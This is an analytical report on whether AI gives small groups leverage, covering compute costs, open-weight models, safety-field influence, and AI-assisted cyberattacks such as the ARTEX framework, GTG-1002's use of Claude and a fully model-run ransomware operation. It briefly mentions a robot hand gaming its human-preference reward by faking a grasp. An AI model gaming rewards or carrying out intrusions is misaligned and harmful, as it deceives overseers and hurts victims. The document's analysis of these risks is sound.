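Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the actors who already lead.

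The access effect can be very large. Training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, the collection used in AlexNet's contest, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level of performance will fall about a thousandfold in five years.

Suppose that rate holds and a new capability costs $1 billion to train today. A company with $1 billion gets it now, a start-up with $1 million gets it in five years, and a hobbyist with $1,000 gets it in ten. But by the time the start-up gets that capability, the company's $1 billion buys what would have cost $1 trillion at the beginning, so the start-up is still five years behind. If the company had raised its budget to $10 billion by then, the start-up would be almost seven years behind.

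The leaders have in fact raised their budgets. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investment grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. In Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta comes to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion:

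| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

At the third-quarter rate, the four companies spend the price of the Bun translation about every six seconds. Much of the money pays for running models and for ordinary cloud computing, so the total overstates what they spend on training. They may also have to slow their spending. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Google's parent company lost nearly $500 billion of its market value in one day as investors questioned whether such spending would pay off. If the companies stopped increasing their budgets, rising spending would no longer widen their lead over smaller actors, but the lead would not disappear.

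Small actors catch up when better performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost nothing. But a tiny lead can be worth a great deal where people compete directly, as in financial trading. Leaders may also keep their algorithms secret, or lose their technical lead but keep their customers because switching is inconvenient.

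### Models that anyone can download

Pilz and colleagues begin their model by assuming that people can use only the AI systems they train themselves, but Land and Sumner trained none. A small actor can rent a model from its developer or download an open-weight one. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months.

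Both figures come from an index that combines many tests, and the lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months in following furniture assembly from photographs. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which may make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are.

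The lag is a few months, rather than the years in the example above, because a developer with a large budget has already paid for the training. The small actor's leverage therefore depends on that developer publishing its models. If the developer keeps its next model private, people who build on the old one will fall further behind.

The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines what people can do without it. Puri compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also estimated that ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough to repeat every disinformation, voice-cloning and fraud campaign he studied, using models of under 30 billion parameters.

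Puri acknowledges that a benchmark score doesn't prove that a model is useful, and that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out such campaigns. Even if they could, the organisers would still have to get the generated messages to people and convince them. His results are good evidence that computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to this kind of work, but weaker evidence about how much harm one person could do.

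### Teaching a model what people want

A small team of safety researchers has had a very large effect on AI at least once. In 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, led by Paul Christiano, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as making a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip.

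Their method has three steps, which repeat during training. First, a person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. Second, the researchers train a separate model to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, r:

chance that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is 73% if A scores one point more, and 88% if it scores two points more. The robot then practises whatever earns a high predicted score. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

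OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Some form of training on human preferences is now a standard part of making a chatbot.

Others had trained AI systems on human feedback since the 2000s, and companies had a strong commercial reason to make language models follow instructions, so someone else would probably have developed a similar method within a few years. The safety benefit is incomplete, because people can reward behaviour that only looks good. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Still, six people changed how almost every developer trains chatbots,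 probably sooner than anyone else would have.

### A small field with little money

The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, of whom about 600 did technical research. His estimate for 2022 was about 400 in total. Philanthropists gave the field roughly $100 million in 2024. The 2025 headcount and the funding figure are rough, because people disagree about what counts as safety work and companies don't publish everything they spend on it, and both are probably too low for late 2026.

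Even if philanthropic funding has since tripled, the four technology companies' capital spending this year is more than 2,000 times as large. The comparison is imperfect, since safety researchers use some of those data centres too. But it shows that people in the field cannot expect to win by outspending anyone, which is why they hope for leverage. Having a small budget is not evidence that they have achieved it.

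The effects of grants are particularly hard to judge. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy pledged $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and the foundation's director joined OpenAI's board to influence how it handled safety. By 2019 Microsoft had invested $1 billion, so OpenAI could have managed without the grant. We would need to know what the board seat changed before crediting the foundation with making OpenAI more careful, and whether other donors or investors would have replaced the money before blaming it for OpenAI's growth.

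Some critics think the AI safety field has relied too much on small groups of experts. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 opinion article, argues that safety researchers focused on private meetings with executives and officials, and left the public debate to industry lobbyists and angry populists. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, claims to have raised $140 million, more than philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. By contrast, a March protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew a few hundred people at most. The article argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over large companies than researchers do.

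Anton Leicht, a commentator whom Transformer interviewed, disagrees. He thinks the field's main strengths are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. It might also win popular measures, such as limits on data centres, while neglecting the extreme risks that most worry the experts. Both views are plausible, but neither side has much evidence about what would have happened under the other strategy.

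### Evaluators, whistleblowers and letters

Small organisations that test AI models have influenced how companies describe their safety rules. In 2023 METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea that a developer should say in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies.

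This was a large effect for an organisation with a few dozen people at most. Governments were also pressing companies for safety policies in late 2023, so METR may mainly have influenced what the policies contained. Its leverage is limited because an outside evaluator can usually test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it, and a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes.

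Whistleblowers have had their clearest successes on narrow issues. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him, like other departing staff, to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI quickly said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise. Many others knew about the agreements but had a strong financial reason to stay silent, so the secret might have lasted much longer without him and the few others who spoke up.

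The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish staff who raise safety concerns. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some of these whistleblowers, but the letter may not be the reason, because a California bill from early 2024 already contained similar protections. More than 100 employees of AI companies signed another letter in September 2024 in support of that bill, but the governor vetoed it.

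Employees have the most power when their employer can't replace them. In November 2023, OpenAI's six-member board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because the company would have been worth very little without them. A few safety researchers who threaten to resign are in a much weaker position, unless many colleagues would follow them.

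When employees persuade their company to drop a project, the work may just move to another company. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other contractors continued the project, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. The employees changed Google's policy for several years, but had much less effect on what the American military could do.

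The same problem applies to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026. Slowing one company may give its rivals time to catch up, so a letter about the pace of AI development has its full effect only if it reaches several companies or the governments that regulate them. It is also hard to know whether a company slowed down because of its employees, a regulator, a delayed data centre or an accident of its own. A letter is more likely to have mattered if the company adopts a specific demand that nobody else was making.

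### AI systems as safety researchers

If AI systems can do safety research, the small number of people in the field may matter less. In an August 2026 study, AI systems working as researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, which are cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. One person supervising many such systems may be able to test far more ideas than before, as Sumner did with code.

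The study's comparison with human researchers needs caution because the result depends on how long the people had, how well they knew the problem and how much computing power they could use. A system can also beat people on ten known failures and still be unable to find a new one. Mitigating a failure usually means changing a model until it passes a test. Kelley's question about Bun applies again here, since a model that passes may still misbehave in situations the test doesn't cover.

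Automation could also widen the gap between large and small actors. A company that runs 1,000 automated researchers on its own chips benefits more than a non-profit that can afford ten, and it can use them to make models more capable instead of safer. Suppose 1,000 people work on safety and 20,000 on capabilities, and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. Safety work grows tenfold but remains about 5% of the total. Automation would raise that share only if safety research were easier to automate than capabilities research, or if companies devoted more of their computing power to safety.

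### Has safety work made AI more dangerous?

Critics argue that safety researchers have sometimes sped up the technology they were worried about. According to Transformer, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety left and founded Anthropic in 2021, which gave OpenAI another competitor. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compares this to the three biggest oil companies all having founders who were deeply worried about climate change.

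The 2017 paper on human preferences is an especially awkward case. It helped make language models pleasant enough for ordinary people to use, and the success of ChatGPT led other companies to invest far more in AI. Two of the paper's six co-authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic, and a third, Shane Legg, had already co-founded DeepMind.

Defenders reply that most of this would have happened anyway. Google demonstrated a conversational language model in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI found that training a model on examples of good answers, without any comparisons, made it much more useful, so a popular chatbot did not strictly need the new method. Christiano has also argued that researchers needed the new method as a first step towards ways of controlling more capable systems. Anthropic's defenders usually say that other companies would have built powerful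 models regardless, and that a more cautious developer can study the most capable models and show rivals which safeguards are practical.

The reply is fairly strong for the 2017 method, since useful alternatives existed. But it also reduces the credit the researchers deserve. If someone else would have developed the method a year later, the paper brought forward both the better-behaved chatbots and the investment boom by at most about a year. So defenders of safety work can't credit it with all of the good while dismissing the harm as inevitable.

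The case for starting new companies is weaker. Another well-funded competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, even if its founders would rather go slowly. It also needs capable models to attract customers and investors. Its safety research would have to be good enough, and rivals would have to adopt enough of it, to make up for the pressure it adds. A small group that publishes tests or safeguards without training a leading model adds much less pressure.

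## Does AI favour small attackers or defenders in computer security?

So far, AI has helped small attackers mainly against organisations that neglect basic security. Defenders who adopt AI quickly can use it to find and fix flaws that people had missed for years, but many organisations still lack protections that were standard a decade ago. Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender therefore depends heavily on which organisation the attacker targets.

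### What each side has going for it

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collects nine arguments that computer security favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considers how AI might change each. He expects AI to strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged, so he gives no overall answer. He calls his judgements preliminary.

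The argument that attackers need only one success is right about breaking in, because an intruder can try many ways in and needs only one to work. The argument that they must get through every defence is right about what follows, when the intruder has to complete several more steps, such as finding valuable data and copying it out, before anyone notices. Modest changes in the chance of completing each step can therefore greatly change the chance of completing them all. If five steps remain and the intruder has an 80% chance of completing each, the chance of completing all five is 33%. An AI tool that raised each chance to 95% would raise the overall chance to 77%, while a defender who lowered each to 60% would cut it to 8%.

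Attackers can also afford to fail. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on their own, don't have to be expert hackers to be useful to criminals. An attack is worth trying for money when:

p × V > c

Here p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from a success, and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a small business would pay a $5,000 ransom. If each attempt takes $500 of a skilled hacker's time, the hacker must succeed more than 10% of the time to make a profit. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $5, a success rate just above 0.1% is enough.

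Both sides can easily copy expertise once somebody has built it into a program, just as a software company can send one fix to every customer. Defenders know their own networks and can watch and rearrange them, while an intruder has to explore them. Some defenders can also use the most capable models before the public does. Going by Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills, this gives them about half a year to prepare.

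Half a year is little help to an organisation that does not install fixes, and publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 real, public flaws when given their descriptions, and 7% without them. Newer models are far better at finding flaws unaided, but a description still removes the need to search.

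Attackers have become faster too. Mayoral-Vilches also cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws for which exploits exist, in which the median time before an exploit appeared fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, five in 2023 and zero in 2025. Most of the fall came before AI agents could do much hacking, so AI cannot be the main cause. The latest figures are also biased downwards, because the data cannot yet include a flaw published in 2025 whose first exploit appears two years later. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools, so he has a commercial interest in his conclusion that "human-paced security is finished". Still, taking a month to install a fix is probably riskier than it was in 2018.

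### Firms that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that people discussing AI and computer security pay too little attention to ordinary companies. Large technology companies have well-staffed security teams and can try new defences quickly. Most firms are *trailing-edge organisations*, which run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes slowly. According to UK government figures from 2025, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor login, which requires a password and another proof of identity, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

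Firms that neglected security often escaped harm, because attacks needed skilled people at nearly every stage and there were far more vulnerable firms than skilled criminals. Turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average, according to a 2017 study that Murphy and Stone cite. Well-paid software jobs attracted many of the people who could do it, and the fear of arrest deterred others. A small accountancy firm with poor security might go years without trouble because no capable criminal had time for it.

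AI removes this protection by making attempts cheaper. In the ransom example, a 1% chance of breaching a firm would not be worth a $500 attempt, but would easily be worth a $5 one. Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to develop exploits sooner, so a trailing-edge firm that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow.

Garfinkel and Dafoe predict that defenders will have the advantage in the long run, but this depends on defenders investing more as attackers do. If a firm never looks for flaws in its own systems, attackers can use every flaw they find there, however much other firms spend on security. Murphy and Stone expect many firms to invest only after an attack has hurt them. Even then, a firm may spend too little, because the customers whose data it loses bear much of the harm.

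Small firms that keep their email and files with Google or Microsoft get some protection from those companies' security teams without hiring anyone. Murphy and Stone acknowledge this, but point out that such firms often also run software of their own. Their August 2025 paper was a forecast, and several attacks in 2026 fit it well, especially in the kinds of weakness the attackers used.

### A state-backed campaign

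The best-known AI-assisted attack is better evidence that AI helps attackers work at scale than that it gives small actors leverage. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it called GTG-1002 using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work and that a small number of the attacks succeeded.

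If people did only 10–20% of the work, and their share was not the hardest part, the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. But this gain went to a group that already had plenty of resources. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and treating public information as secret.

The estimate comes from Anthropic, which could see what Claude had done but also sells Claude. Other evidence often has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues relied on analyses by AI companies when they reported in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks. These companies have the best view of how people misuse their models, but outsiders usually cannot check what they publish.

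### Campaigns by one person or a few

A campaign in early 2026 is closer to a test of what a small attacker can do. Between 11 January and 18 February, an attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use as firewalls, in more than 55 countries. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited technical ability, seeking money and probably not working for the Russian government. It reported that the attacker used several commercial AI services in every phase of the campaign. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* quotes Amazon's judgement that the same scale would once have required a "significantly larger and more skilled team".

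The attacker got into FortiGate devices whose owners had left the management systems reachable from the internet, with weak passwords and no two-factor login. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in FortiGate's software. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) adds that the attacker showed little ability to break into well-protected systems. Criminals were automatically guessing weak passwords long before language models existed, so some of these break-ins could have happened without AI. AI probably made more difference after the break-ins, since a novice who gets into hundreds of unfamiliar networks still has to work out what to do there.

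A free tool then made this kind of attack easier to repeat. In July 2026 a programmer using the name "Autumn-27" released ARTEX, which directs AI agents to look for ways into a computer system. Security professionals call this *penetration testing* when they do it with the owner's permission. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, but users can connect it to models from several companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had begun using it by August. The FBI found that some went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in less than three hours. It also warned that small groups could now run several campaigns at once.

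In late September an attacker used the agentic tool ARTEX and several AI models against South Korean banks, and stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reports that the attacker targeted supporting networks with weaker security, so the core banking systems were not affected. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that one target was a service that brokers used to check on loans. Researchers believe the attacker wanted money and probably speaks Chinese, but nobody has firmly established the attacker's identity. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, thinks human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale.

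Another South Korean case shows how much work can remain after a break-in. Police arrested seven people on suspicion of hacking about 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026 and stealing 8.2 million records. The alleged ringleader had already worked in penetration testing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that he began using AI heavily in August 2026, after which the operation grew considerably. But the gang still recruited people through Telegram to phone victims and pressure them.

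The gang demanded about $272,000 in total from 38 organisations. Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt* reports that only one of them paid, and the payment was $226. In the formula above, AI had lowered c, the cost of breaking in, but V was close to zero because almost none of the victims were willing to pay.

Autumn-27, the programmer who wrote ARTEX, may have affected more organisations than any one of these attackers, apparently without meaning to. Autumn-27 said the tool was only for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but other people continued to share copies and a paid version. ARTEX may still have made only a modest difference, since many of the attackers could have used one of the five similar frameworks that Infosecurity Magazine lists.

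Attackers also spend little on AI. The copies of ARTEX that the FBI traced to attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially a cheap family from DeepSeek. Amazon found one group stealing customers' access keys for paid AI services, then using those services to search for more keys. Amazon called this a "self-sustaining operation", according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

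Forecasters did not clearly foresee how soon attackers would automate so much of their work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had predicted that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled people would still need to take part. In July 2026 researchers documented the first ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. The NCSC's prediction covered only advanced attacks, so this case does not necessarily contradict it, but less advanced attacks can also shut down a badly protected hospital.

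### Better software and bad passwords

The most encouraging evidence for defenders comes from finding and fixing flaws in code. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. Mayoral-Vilches reports that in the August 2025 final, the systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 86% of the planted flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about, at about $152 per task. DARPA says the teams also repaired 43 of the 63 planted flaws (68%).

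At that price, even a volunteer project like XZ Utils might be able to afford regular checks. The results overstate a little what any one system can do, because they combine the successes of seven teams. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, although the systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic restricted access to the model, giving selected defenders a head start.

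Anthropic's figure of thousands includes flaws the model found, whether or not anyone has fixed them. Even confirming that a flaw is real can take a lot of work. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a team that ran its public code through six AI stages, each checking the one before. A member of staff then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms.

AI may also give defenders more to protect. Murphy and Stone cite Lohn, who expects AI to bring more products, and more complicated ones, as well as better tools for designing them safely. Happe and colleagues conclude that AI favours attackers in the short term, mainly because hacking now takes less skill and costs so little compared with defence. They think the same tools may, in the long run, bring good security to organisations that could not previously afford it. They argue about ethics and incentives and do not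 measure the overall balance, but their argument matches the pattern of offensive-then-defensive scaling.

None of these tools fixes the weaknesses that small attackers relied on most in 2026. In advice published on 24 November, the NCSC said that frameworks such as ARTEX were mostly exploiting default or leaked passwords and badly chosen settings, not new software flaws or old, unpatched ones. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's warning that a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes.

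The defender's advantage of fixing a flaw once for everybody is much weaker here, because each customer chooses its own passwords and settings. Manufacturers can still help, for example by selling devices that don't work until the owner sets up two-factor login. Otherwise, thousands of organisations each have to do the same dull job, and those that neglect it are the easiest targets.

This defensive work is fairly cheap. The NCSC recommends stronger login checks, which reduce an attacker's chance of success (p), and limits on how many requests an account can make, which raise the cost of trying (c). It also suggests planting decoys where no legitimate user would go, which give early warning and use up an AI agent's time and budget. A firm can protect itself from many criminals by lowering p or raising c until the attack is no longer profitable. This works less well against a foreign intelligence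 service, which does not need to make a profit.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

Contests allow a more direct comparison, because both sides can use the same models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 of them for *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025). In each, two AI teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each team tried to repair its own machine while breaking into the other's. The defenders patched flaws in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3%.

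This apparent advantage for defence depended on counting a patch as a success even if it stopped the machine from doing its job. When the researchers also required defenders to keep the service running, their success rate fell to 23.9%. It fell to 15.2% when defenders also had to keep every intruder out. By either standard, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant.

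The stricter standards are closer to what real defenders need, since a hospital's computers must show patients' records as well as be secure. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the sides were equal, because each percentage covers only 46 attempts and the contests could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either side. The contests also used models from 2025. Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches's company, makes the software that controlled the agents, which gives it a reason to present them as effective. But the paper emphasises the weaker results for defence, which suggests that it wasn't written only to sell defensive software.

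In NeuroGrid, a hacking contest organised by the training company Hack The Box, AI teams outperformed human teams by a factor of 3.2 overall, but by only 1.69 in the top 5%. Part of the larger figure may reflect casual human entrants who gave up early. If the difference is real, AI adds most where human skill is lowest, which would help novice attackers but also the office manager who looks after a small firm's computers. Hack The Box sells training to security professionals, so it has an interest in showing that both AI and human experts matter.

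Contest puzzles mostly involve breaking into something, so NeuroGrid gives little information about defence. Real attackers can also choose whom to attack, and real defenders have customers, budgets and managers. The NCSC thinks these practical constraints may determine who benefits.

### Permission to break things

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attacking with AI is mostly a technical problem, while defending with it is mostly an organisational one. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes him calling this an "inconvenient truth" because it suggests that AI attacks will grow while automated defence struggles to keep up.

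An AI agent's mistakes can matter more to a defender than to an attacker. If an agent makes 100 changes a week, and each has a 1% chance of breaking something important, it will break something about once a week on average. A criminal may hardly notice if the agent crashes a victim's computer that often, but a hospital will turn off an agent that shuts down a ward's computers every week. Before a defender lets an agent act alone, the security team has to persuade the people who run each system that the agent will not harm their work, and they may have good reasons to refuse.

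The NCSC therefore advises defenders against simply copying attackers. It has published a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action, so that organisations can start by automating the safest ones, which are often those where the agent only advises a person. Chismon also wants research into proving that an action is safe. For example, if AI could use traffic records to show exactly which routes an organisation's users connect by, the organisation could close the others without cutting anyone off.

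Defenders lose time when an agent has to wait for a person. If the agent sends advice at midnight and nobody reads it until nine in the morning, the advice will come too late to stop an intruder who needs less than three hours.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, replies that attackers can't let an AI agent act without limits either. It might attack the wrong target, alert the victim or leave evidence that identifies its operator. In comments published by Global Security Mag, he points out that an engineer whose agent breaks the company network may face discipline or a lawsuit, but a criminal whose agent makes a mistake may go to prison. He thinks defenders can reduce their own problem by approving types of low-risk, reversible actions in advance and testing how to undo them.

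The 2026 cases partly support him. ARTEX produces a lot of traffic that can set off alarms. The attacker who stole the Korean banks' data left records of AI sessions in folders that anyone could open. In one session, someone had asked for a résumé presenting the campaign's results and had supplied personal details, although researchers could not definitively link these to the attacker. Police had all seven suspects from the Korean gang in custody within four months of the investigation opening, and used their own AI system to sort the evidence.

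But the prospect of prison mainly affects whether someone attacks at all, and does little to slow the agent down once an attacker has accepted the risk. It also deters criminals less in countries that will not arrest them, and deters people who work for a state even less. It should deter small attackers at home most, which helps because AI has added many more people who could become one.

Most of those who responded to Chismon in Global Security Mag work for security companies. Lydia Zhang, the president of Ridge Security, said her company had combined its testing tool with an AI coding agent and reduced an organisation's critical flaws from ten to none in four runs. This was a company's demonstration of its own product, and it does not show how many organisations would let the agent run freely on a system they depend on. Zhang agrees with Chismon that the bigger obstacle is now organisational.

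### What incident counts can show

Incident counts can show that an attack is possible. If a person with limited skills broke into more than 600 firewalls, then doing so doesn't require a large team. Counts are much less reliable for showing whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

Sources often count different things. Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, also used ARTEX in 2026. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, reports that it breached about 140 targets in 11 days. If both reports describe the same campaign, the attackers' known success rate was below 5% based on nine breaches, or close to 70% based on 140.

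Reports of an attack in October on customers of ConnectWise, which sells backup software, differ in a similar way. Infosecurity Magazine says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers' systems. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* says only that they tried to sign in to that many. The security company Huntress found that they had compromised at least 162.

Successful attacks can increase even as defences improve, so even an accurate count of them would not show who is gaining. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in one year and 10% succeed, which gives 100 break-ins. The next year AI lets them make 10,000 attempts, but better defences cut their success rate to 2%, which gives 200. The number of break-ins has doubled even though each attempt is a fifth as likely to succeed, and both changes matter in judging who is gaining.

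National statistics are hard to interpret for other reasons. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A year earlier, it had helped with 429 and classed 204 as nationally significant. Judged by these figures alone, British defenders had a good year, even though AI agents became much better at hacking.

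That would be a hasty conclusion. The NCSC's year ended just as attackers were starting to use ARTEX, and the number of nationally significant incidents had more than doubled the year before without any comparable change in AI. Victims may also not report attacks. If AI mainly leads criminals to attack more small firms, a count of nationally significant incidents will hardly change. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still expects an "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

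It is also hard to tell which attacks involved AI. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer. Researchers know a lot about the Korean bank attacks because the attacker left the records where others could find them, so careless criminals are probably overrepresented among known cases. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count excludes panels that attackers have hidden properly.

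Better data may come from the European Union, where since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first notice due within 24 hours. Mayoral-Vilches doubts that the reports will stay informative, because AI tools may soon be probing every exposed product constantly. The reports also cover only flaws in products, so they may miss criminals who log in with leaked passwords.

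## Could a small group cause mass harm with biology or cheap weapons?

Small groups have occasionally killed thousands of people. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 in an attack that cost al-Qaeda roughly half a million dollars. No small group has come close to that toll with a biological weapon or cheap drones. Whether one could do so is harder to judge than the risk from criminal hackers. Hackers mostly want money and give up when an attack is no longer profitable, but someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care what an attack costs.

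### Is harming easier than helping?

Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that it is much easier to cause great harm than an equal benefit. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. Few will ever get the chance to save as many, because that many people would have to be in danger and the driver would have to be able to rescue them.

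The two philosophers were answering Harris (2010), who called their claim "totally implausible" in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. They had supported it with the case of a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes. Harris replied with the case of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. He also pointed out that a nurse can vaccinate 32 children about as quickly as a gunman can shoot 32 people. Vaccines and guns both took a long time to develop, and a vaccine that wipes out a disease keeps saving lives every year.

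Persson and Savulescu accept that such rescues happen, but say they depend on rare circumstances. They estimate that a person in a rich country could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most effective charities. This is possible only because the world is so unequal and because many other people have built good charities. For a fair comparison, they suggest imagining a world with equally efficient "harm agencies" and no police to stop people using them.

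They also compare a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stand and falls if one is removed. They conclude that killing someone does more harm than saving the same person does good, because the rescue is only one of many things that person needs to go on living. This conflicts with their definition of a benefit as making someone better off than they would have been without the action. Under that definition, a woman saved from drowning gains all the years she goes on to live.

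The comparison between doing harm and preventing it works better when the whole world is at stake. Harris says that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu reply that rescuers would have to stop every such madman, because only one needs to succeed.

They are right that most people have more opportunities to kill than to rescue. But their argument is about what people could do, and very few drivers ever steer into a crowd. If there were a billion drivers and ten such attacks a year, the chance of any one driver doing it in a given year would be one in 100 million. That is reassuring when each attack kills a few people, but much less reassuring if a single attack could kill millions.

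### A black ball in the urn

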